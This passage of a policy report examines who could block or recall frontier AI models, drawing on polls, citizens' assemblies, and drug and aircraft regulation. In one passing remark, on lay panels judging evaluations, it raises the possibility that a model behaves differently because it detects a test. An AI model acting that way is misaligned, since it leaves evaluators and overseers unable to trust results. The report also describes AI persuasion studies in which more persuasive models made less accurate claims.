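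Cambridge was also the only place where the people consulted had cross-examined experts, and the only one where the block ended within a year. Studying a technology does not always make people less fearful of it, since participants in GM Nation? became more opposed as they engaged with the subject. The options people were given may have mattered more. The Cambridge board could recommend safeguards, whereas Austrians had to accept or reject the start-up law as it stood, even if they would have accepted the reactor with stricter safety rules. An authority that asks the public about a model release should therefore offer conditions and a temporary hold as options, as well as yes or no.

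### Differences from frontier AI

All three blocks applied to a fixed place. A city can inspect a laboratory, and a country can see whether a power station is running or a field contains a banned crop. Even so, Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who steered the Cambridge ordinance through, doubted that a city could stop the research. Dalton quotes her in *City Council Approves DNA Research* as saying that scientists would otherwise "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Training a frontier model requires far larger facilities than a basement, but a block in one country can't stop published weights from spreading.

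The technologies also developed slowly. Zwentendorf took years to build, and Harvard's laboratory was still unfinished when the council decided. The Swiss could import food during the moratorium, so most consumers lost very little, whereas Fable 5's users immediately lost a tool they were already using.

These three cases are well known because somebody blocked something, so they can't show how often the public would block a technology if it had the power. They also can't show how often blocking would be right, because nobody can observe whether Zwentendorf would have had an accident if it had run. To estimate either rate, researchers would also have to count the cases in which towns didn't restrict their laboratories or voters rejected a campaign to block a technology.

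## What the public says about AI decisions in polls and after deliberation

In polls conducted in Britain and the United States in 2025 and 2026, large majorities wanted somebody outside the AI companies to be able to stop a dangerous product, but respondents agreed much less about who that should be. A few companies and governments have also had members of the public study AI before giving an opinion, usually on narrower questions. No electorate has voted on a frontier model the way Austrians voted on their nuclear reactor.

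### The power to stop an AI product

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,513 people in Britain (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). In the full results, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators, "and not just private companies", could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI*, 2025).

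That question was about recalls rather than new releases, and it did not include a trade-off. In late 2025, the institute asked 1,928 UK adults about both new releases and trade-offs. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. The 89% figure is probably too high, because people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Also, nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, and the question did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

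Americans gave a similar answer when Gallup asked them to choose between two positions. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Many of the 80% must also want the United States to lead, since 79% of respondents said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others.

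Slower development is a vague loss, however, and people who rely on a particular model might feel differently about a recall that took it away overnight, as the June order did to users of Fable 5. About half of Americans use chatbots and 24% use one every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February.

### Pausing, slowing and banning

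In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico on whether AI development should continue. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% said AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to carry on because of the benefits. Support for a pause was 58% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% among those who voted for Donald Trump.

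Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options instead of two. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The polls used different samples and wording, but many people who choose a pause over carrying on seem to prefer a milder option.

A specific proposal can still win over many people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and banning "superintelligent" systems altogether. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters in a Data for Progress poll agreed with the plan. Its condition for ending the pause may make it easier to accept, though respondents could also have been reacting to the ban or the promise of a regulator.

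The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tested the effect of the alternatives more directly by giving the same 1,007 likely voters several pairs of options on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. Support for a local ban on data centres also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the data centre came with safeguards.

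The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Its wording favored oversight, since the standards were meant to stop AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, while the option without regulation put all the responsibility on users. The 19-point range within a single survey is a reason to distrust any one headline figure. It also suggests that a referendum offering only "release" or "block" would record more support for blocking than a ballot that included conditions.

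### Whom people trust to decide

In two more surveys, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or the states should lead (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The results depend heavily on which authorities are listed and whether people can choose more than one.

| Pollster | Question | Answers |
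|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Who should be most responsible for safe use? (several answers) | Independent regulator 58%, companies 58% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test systems before release? (several answers) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Fox News | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| AI Policy Institute | Government-led or company-led standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
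| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Should the federal government or the states lead? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |

The industry came first in the Fox News poll only because support for government was split among three options. Together those options received 61%, close to the 62% who chose government-led standards when the AI Policy Institute asked a question with two options. In Britain, people aged 18 to 44 were more likely to name companies than a regulator as most responsible for safety, while people over 55 were more likely to name a regulator.

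Polls show public support for government oversight but little confidence in the government. In the Pew Research Center survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean towards them, and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so people's confidence seems to depend on who runs the government.

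Polls that name the administration or the political parties find that many people distrust them on AI. *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), a survey of 1,800 registered voters for the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, found that 36% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the Trump Administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55% had little or none. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

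Trust in AI companies is no higher. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in their leaders. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Parker reports that 84% of British respondents were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

A body independent of both would therefore start with an advantage. The 72% support for having independent experts test AI systems also suggests this, although testing is a smaller power than deciding. When a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey asked how policy debates on AI should divide their attention, Americans on average gave 57% to science and 42% to the public's values, which is little support for leaving decisions to experts alone.

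*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties preferred the American public to Silicon Valley billionaires as decision-makers on AI. The options offered favoured the public, and the poll was commissioned for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. In the British survey, which used a more neutral question, 50% of people felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% felt that they did.

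### How firm these opinions are

Voters can believe alarming things about AI without caring much about AI policy. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it among their two most important issues. AI also came last of the 13 issues in the poll Gold reported. Politicians may lose few votes by ignoring preferences that voters hold this weakly, and a well-funded campaign might change those preferences cheaply.

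The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, once in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The correlation between a person's two answers on how AI would affect the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. So the attitudes are real, but many people changed their answers within four months. Some of that change will be noise, such as a respondent hesitating between "somewhat" and "very".

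The averages barely changed. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error, and the share who thought it had done too much stayed at 8%. The second round of interviews began four days after the order against Anthropic and ended after the government lifted it. The results show no sign that the first government shutdown of a leading model made Americans think regulation had gone too far.

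General poll questions about a power to stop AI also leave out most of what a law would have to settle. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for AI "kill switches" leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A person who supports the power in a poll has probably not considered these points, and deliberation is supposed to give people the chance to do so.

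### A deliberative poll with a control group

The best-known American test of whether deliberation changes opinions, America in One Room, covered immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment rather than AI. It was one of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, and it brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The polling organisation NORC had recruited them from a random sample. They discussed the issues with each other and questioned experts and politicians. A control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaires without attending.

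In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues (2021) found that the two parties' supporters moved closer together on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart, and disliked each other less. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

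The control group makes this stronger evidence than the closed discussion groups in Britain's GM debate, which had none. But it can't separate the effect of talking from that of the briefing papers. Agreement also doesn't show that people got closer to the truth. The question of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen has a right answer, though questions about immigration may not have a single one.

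### What companies and governments have asked the public about AI

In October 2023, Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University used his method for a Community Forum on generative AI, where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated online about how chatbots should behave. Afterwards, most participants accepted chatbots that act like humans, and chatbots that use past conversations to give better answers, as long as users know about it. Meta published the results but never promised to follow them.

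Anthropic's experiment that year went further, because the participants' answers shaped a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the one Anthropic had written.

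They then trained a small model on each list. The two models were equally good at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic didn't sell that model, but it later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Few other public consultations can be traced to a change in a commercial AI product. The participants never met or heard from experts, though, so the exercise was more like an unusually flexible poll than an assembly.

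In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. In January 2024 it reported that opinions could change from day to day and that people without good internet access were hard to reach. It set up a team to build on the work. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and amended parts of its published rules.

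Belgium held the most conventional assembly. During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, the government invited 60 people chosen by lot to spend three weekends between February and April considering the role of AI in the EU. They heard from specialists and wrote recommendations, which the government wanted to use in setting the EU's priorities for the following years. Negotiators had already settled the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023. The citizens could still comment on how Europe should use AI, but it was too late for them to influence who would have the power to withdraw a model.

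No citizens' assembly has ruled on the release of an actual frontier model. In their exercises, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI asked about a model's behavior and values, and assumed that the company would release something. Critics found the same limit on the agenda in the Swiss and French consensus conferences. A company has an obvious reason to prefer questions about behavior and values, because it can follow the public's advice on whether a chatbot should seem human without giving up a launch.

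### Whether a lay panel could judge a dangerous model

The Cambridge board of 1976 shows that nine residents can master a technical dispute about safety, given 75 hours of testimony and seven months. A panel on an AI model would have much less time, but some of the evidence would be easier to follow than the evidence on recombinant DNA. Suppose that in an evaluation, 14 of 40 novices succeed in planning a laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 4 of another 40 using an ordinary search engine. Most people can understand that result and have an opinion about whether it is acceptable.

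Lay panel members would struggle to judge the doubts behind a test result. An expert would ask whether the task was close enough to making a weapon, whether the testers got the best out of the model, and whether the model behaved differently because it detected a test. Lay people can question witnesses on these points, but only if somebody tells them what to ask about. The Boston panel heard one-sided testimony on school computers. To avoid this, a panel on a frontier model would need at least one well-informed opponent with full access to the test results, and such a person may be hard to find outside the developer. Some results would also be too dangerous to publish, so members would have to accept secrecy or work from summaries.

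Lay panels seem better suited to deciding how much risk to accept than to estimating how much risk a model poses. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has compared a panel's verdicts on AI models with those of trained evaluators.

### Speed and standing panels

A poll can be done in days. Public First interviewed its sample between 13 and 15 September, and Politico published the results on the 16th. Deliberation itself can be almost as quick, and America in One Room lasted only a weekend, but the preparation is slow. Organisers have to draw a sample, persuade people to come, agree on a briefing that both sides consider fair, and find witnesses. Belgium's three weekends were spread over about two months, not counting preparation, and the Danish conferences took about six months in all.

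A standing panel would do most of this in advance. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, chosen by lot, serve for 18 months and decide which subjects separate assemblies should study. A similar AI panel could learn the basics before a model appeared, and would then need to study only the new test results. If its members were already trained and paid to keep some weekends free, it might report within two or three weeks of receiving the results. That would be fast enough if developers had to give notice of a release, but far too slow if a model already in public use were causing harm. In that case, somebody else would have to impose a hold first.

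A permanent body has two drawbacks. Members who serve for 18 months learn more but come to resemble the public less, which is a stronger form of Lafont's objection. Companies would also know whom to lobby. Having an official draw a small panel by lot for each case from a large pool of trained citizens would reduce both problems, but it would require training many people who might never serve.

### Using AI to help people deliberate

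AI could make deliberation faster and cheaper by doing the work of a moderator. Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

People in small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and showed the group the highest-ranked statements. Members criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it. In one experiment, a participant in each group also wrote statements as a human mediator. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and they tended to agree with one another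 more by the end. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

The 56% preference for the machine over an untrained volunteer is modest, although the machine can serve thousands of groups at once. Critics point out that the participants never talked to each other, so they couldn't question each other's reasons or be embarrassed by their own. The researchers acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Those failings matter more for decisions about frontier models than for questions like the voting age, because a group could agree on a statement based on a misreading of the test results.

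Using an AI mediator also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that build the best language models also make the products a panel would judge. A slight bias towards "release with conditions" in the mediator's draft statements could shift the outcome without any member noticing. To reduce this risk, an authority could use an open-weight model that outsiders can inspect, or run the same opinions through models from rival developers and compare the drafts.

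### Persuasion by AI

A panel's members might also consult AI on their own, or encounter it without knowing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. Anybody who wanted a model released, or a rival's model blocked, could afford to target every member of a citizens' panel with AI that is more persuasive than the expert witnesses.

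Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues ran an earlier set of experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which makes their persuasiveness more of a concern. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many apparent facts, which a conscientious panel member would also ask for.

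These experiments measured what happens when people interact with a model on their own. In an assembly, other members and opposing witnesses can challenge a false claim before anyone acts on it, but no published experiment has measured how much protection that gives. The protection is probably weakest between sessions, when members read alone at home. Organisers could hold the deliberation over a few consecutive days, keep members' names private until they have reported, and ask them to share anything they learned elsewhere with the group so staff can check it. Meeting in person would also make it harder for a fake member to take part than meeting online.

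Voters in a referendum have none of these protections. A campaign over a popular model would last for weeks, reach millions of people through their phones and give the developer a strong reason to spend heavily. A small panel is easier to protect than an electorate, but swaying it requires persuading far fewer people, since changing eight minds out of fifteen could be enough.

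## The record of drug and aircraft regulators

Most people polled in Britain want companies to prove AI products safe before release, as makers of medicines and airliners already must. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new type of aircraft may carry passengers. Supporters and opponents of approval regulation for AI often cite one of these agencies. Both agencies have made enough decisions for researchers to look for patterns in their mistakes.

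### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before 1962 the FDA could block a new drug, but its approval was not required. A company had to submit evidence that the drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects. The drug had harmed thousands of babies by the time the company withdrew its application in 1962.

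In 1962, Congress changed the default so that no new drug could go on sale without the FDA's consent. The law also required manufacturers to show that their drugs work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

A company still doesn't need the FDA's approval to begin human trials. It submits its plan and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 up to about 300, and Phase 3 several hundred to about 3,000. A dangerous drug therefore harms fewer people if its effects show up early, and the same reasoning is behind releasing an AI model in stages.

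The company then sends the FDA all its data. According to FDA's *Step 4*, doctors, statisticians and other specialists each review their own part of the application, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or missing data. The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The FDA aims to finish its review within six months for drugs that qualify for priority review and about ten months for the rest, not counting time a company spends supplying missing information.

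The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA took this to mean at least two well-controlled Phase 3 studies, with some flexibility. No drug is free of side effects, so the FDA calls a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

Companies fund and run the trials, so the agency depends on data from people who want the drug approved. By its own account, it inspects 300 to 400 clinical investigators a year, comparing their reports with hospital records and laboratory results. About 3% of the inspections find numerous or serious violations, such as falsified data. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests could similarly check their reports against the raw logs.

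When the FDA rejects a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. The company can fix the problem, ask for a hearing or withdraw the application. The agency sometimes consults committees of outside experts before deciding, and usually follows their advice, though it doesn't have to.

Approval can come with conditions, such as further studies or limits on distribution. For serious illnesses without a good treatment, the FDA can also grant "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw approval if the company fails to do so.

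Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years, because the company is entitled to a hearing unless the health secretary declares an imminent hazard. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. A large confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal the following year, but Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. If an AI authority followed the same procedure, recalling a model could take longer than the model would normally have stayed on sale.

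### The cost of waiting

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 law in 1973. He found that companies had introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports his conclusion that the law had halved the flow of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion that didn't work. He put the net cost in avoidable sickness and death at 300 to 400 million dollars a year. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes him comparing the law's overall cost to consumers with a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

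The weakest part of Peltzman's argument is that he judged whether drugs worked largely by whether their sales held up, on the theory that doctors would abandon useless ones. Many patients recover without effective treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and still see many patients improve. By 1984, an FDA review of 3,443 products from before 1962 had found 1,051 of them ineffective. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, criticised Peltzman's analysis in the journal that had published it. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, where the American law didn't apply, so some of the decline must have had other causes.

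Even so, few economists doubt that the law kept some useful drugs from patients or delayed them. Thalidomide doesn't settle the question either, because Kelsey stopped it under the older safety law, before companies had to prove that their drugs worked. The dispute is about whether the benefits of requiring that proof outweighed the harm to patients who went without useful drugs, and that harm is hard to see. The family of someone killed by an approved drug can complain to Congress, but nobody knows who would have survived on a drug that no company developed. Officials who answer to Congress therefore have a reason to be too cautious. Blocking an AI model would do the same kind of hidden harm if, for example, scientists would have used the model to find a treatment.

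Approval rules can also protect companies that already have approval, as Stigler's theory of capture predicts. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that after regulators made it easier to get generic drugs approved in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. In Mulligan's model, consumers gain more from the added competition than they lose from reduced innovation.

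### Approvals just before a deadline

By the late 1980s, patients with AIDS were demonstrating outside the FDA for faster approvals. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within set time limits and risked losing fee income if it didn't. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), by the congressional audit office GAO, found that review times still largely reflected the agency's goals.

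Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* with Moss, suspected that rushing to meet deadlines made drug approvals less safe. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

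The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those rates amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result substantially.

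In a follow-up study of more drugs over more years, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when time ran out, as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, approvals had not surged in the sixth month. The researchers also analyzed 337 drugs from after 1992, allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. A drug approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

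FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli contested this as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argued that the data contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. As agency employees, they had an interest in that answer, but their objection is plausible, because drugs that take reviewers until the deadline may be harder cases.

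Evidence from informal deadlines avoids part of this problem. Cohen, Gurun and Li studied 3,312 US drug applications and 4,871 European approvals, and found that approvals surged before holidays and at the end of the month and year. According to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), about 15% of American approvals came in December, and the surges moved with each country's holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious harm, though the researchers found no sign that they were harder to review. They estimate that the rushes lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, a range too wide to support much more than the direction of the effect. They suggest that reviewers get immediate credit for an approval, while the side effects appear later. This would push reviewers towards approval, the opposite of the bias that worried Peltzman.

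In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly, or putting some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. An AI authority could similarly let a hosted model launch on a deadline but require another review before the developer publishes the weights. The authority would also need to keep the last few days of a review from being rushed, because Carpenter and colleagues think rushed officials may neglect a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. The equivalent for an AI model would be its safeguards.

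### How much evidence to demand

Regulators conventionally allow at most a 2.5% chance that a trial will make an ineffective drug look effective, whatever the disease. Companies usually recruit enough patients to keep the chance of missing an effective drug near 20%. In a 2015 working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo note that clinical researchers borrowed these figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than rejecting an effective drug.

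Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead chose the limit that minimised the expected harm to patients. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the quantity to minimise is

p₀ × α × C₁ + p₁ × β × C₂

Here p₀ is the chance that the drug doesn't work, α is the chance of approving it if it doesn't, and C₁ is the harm that approval would do. In the other half, p₁ is the chance that the drug works, β is the chance of rejecting it if it does, and C₂ is what patients would lose as a result. With a given number of patients, lowering α raises β. The study estimated the harms from US data on death and disability.

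For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best value of α was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional limit. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the limit. The FDA was therefore too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. The 2015 version found an intermediate value of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver.

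Drug trials are usually designed so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one has a 20% chance of failing. Raising the first limit to 25%, without adding patients, would cut the second figure to about 2%. Among 100 effective and 100 ineffective drugs, the regulator would approve about 18 more that work and 22 or 23 more that don't. That is probably a good trade for patients who will soon die without treatment.

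The same calculation would be much harder to defend for AI. Cancer patients who take a doubtful drug accept the risk for themselves, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have agreed to the risk. There are also no data on harm from loss of control comparable to the data on cancer deaths. But the method also works in reverse. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the limit a regulator uses implies how it weighs the two mistakes. Outsiders could work out the weights implied by an AI authority's decisions and ask whether the public agrees with them.

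### The Covid vaccines

On 20 November 2020 Pfizer asked the FDA to authorise its Covid vaccine for emergency use, and the agency did so three weeks later. Emergency authorisation needs less evidence than full approval, but Pfizer's trial had roughly 44,000 participants. Of these, 162 who received a placebo fell ill with Covid, compared with eight who received the vaccine. The agency's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention.

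Preparation made much of this speed possible. The FDA had announced in June that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, so the standard was settled before the results came in. Companies overlapped the stages of their trials, and the government paid for doses before knowing whether they worked. In October the agency asked for at least two months of safety data on half or more of the participants, despite objections from the White House.

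By December 2020, more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid, so even a short delay in authorising the vaccine did harm. The United States authorised it nine days after Britain. The first doses were scarce and took weeks to protect people, so each day of review led to far fewer than 2,000 deaths. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan, a former White House economist, credits the accelerated approval with "unprecedented net benefits".

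The agency had acted quickly earlier that year with a worse result. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, for hospital patients with Covid. It had little evidence that the drug helped, and revoked the authorisation in June. The vaccine decision was almost as urgent but rested on a large trial with a target the agency had published in advance. An AI authority that waited for an emergency to choose its tests would be acting more as the agency did with hydroxychloroquine.

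### How an airliner gets approved

An aircraft maker applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers the design. The maker and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for new features the rules don't cover. The maker then uses calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that the design complies. Certifying an entirely new type can take five to nine years. The maker also needs approval for its factory, and each finished plane needs its own airworthiness certificate.

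A failure that would destroy the plane must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. No test programme could fly that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of individual parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, for example, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The accuracy of the calculation depends on its assumptions about how the parts and the pilots will behave.

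The FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything itself, and federal law lets it delegate. Since 2009, large manufacturers have run units of their own employees who approve documents and witness tests on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members at the time of the 737 MAX, while the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen people. The agency's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

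### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

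After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. It later made MCAS much more powerful without making sure that everyone at the agency who needed to know was told.

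Boeing also had a commercial reason to downplay MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. The company asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The committee found that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of problems and didn't report them. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

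The FAA's response to the first crash may be its most serious mistake. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China grounded the plane within a day and most other countries followed, but the FAA waited until 13 March, three days after the accident. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's original certificate, a form of the shared-test problem, but their separate powers to ground the plane protected passengers before the FAA acted.

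An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it, though other investigations blamed delegation. From 2009 to 2025, American airlines flew many aircraft certified under this system without a crash that killed everyone on board. Delegation seems to work when company staff can report problems safely and the regulator knows which parts to check itself, but neither condition was met for MCAS.

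Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA approves each of their employees who acts on the agency's behalf. Anyone who pressures those employees can face a penalty. In January 2024 a panel nevertheless blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The fault was in production rather than design, and the FAA responded by limiting how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month.

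### Aduhelm and the revolving door

In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. Biogen had stopped two trials early because they seemed likely to fail. When more data came in, one trial showed a small benefit at a high dose and the other showed none. Asked whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, 10 of the 11 voting members said no and the other was uncertain.

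The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021. It granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared protein deposits from the brain, a basis for approval it had not asked the committee to consider. Three of its advisers resigned. Two House committees later investigated and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over 12 months. They criticised the agency and the company for working together on a briefing document for the advisers. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

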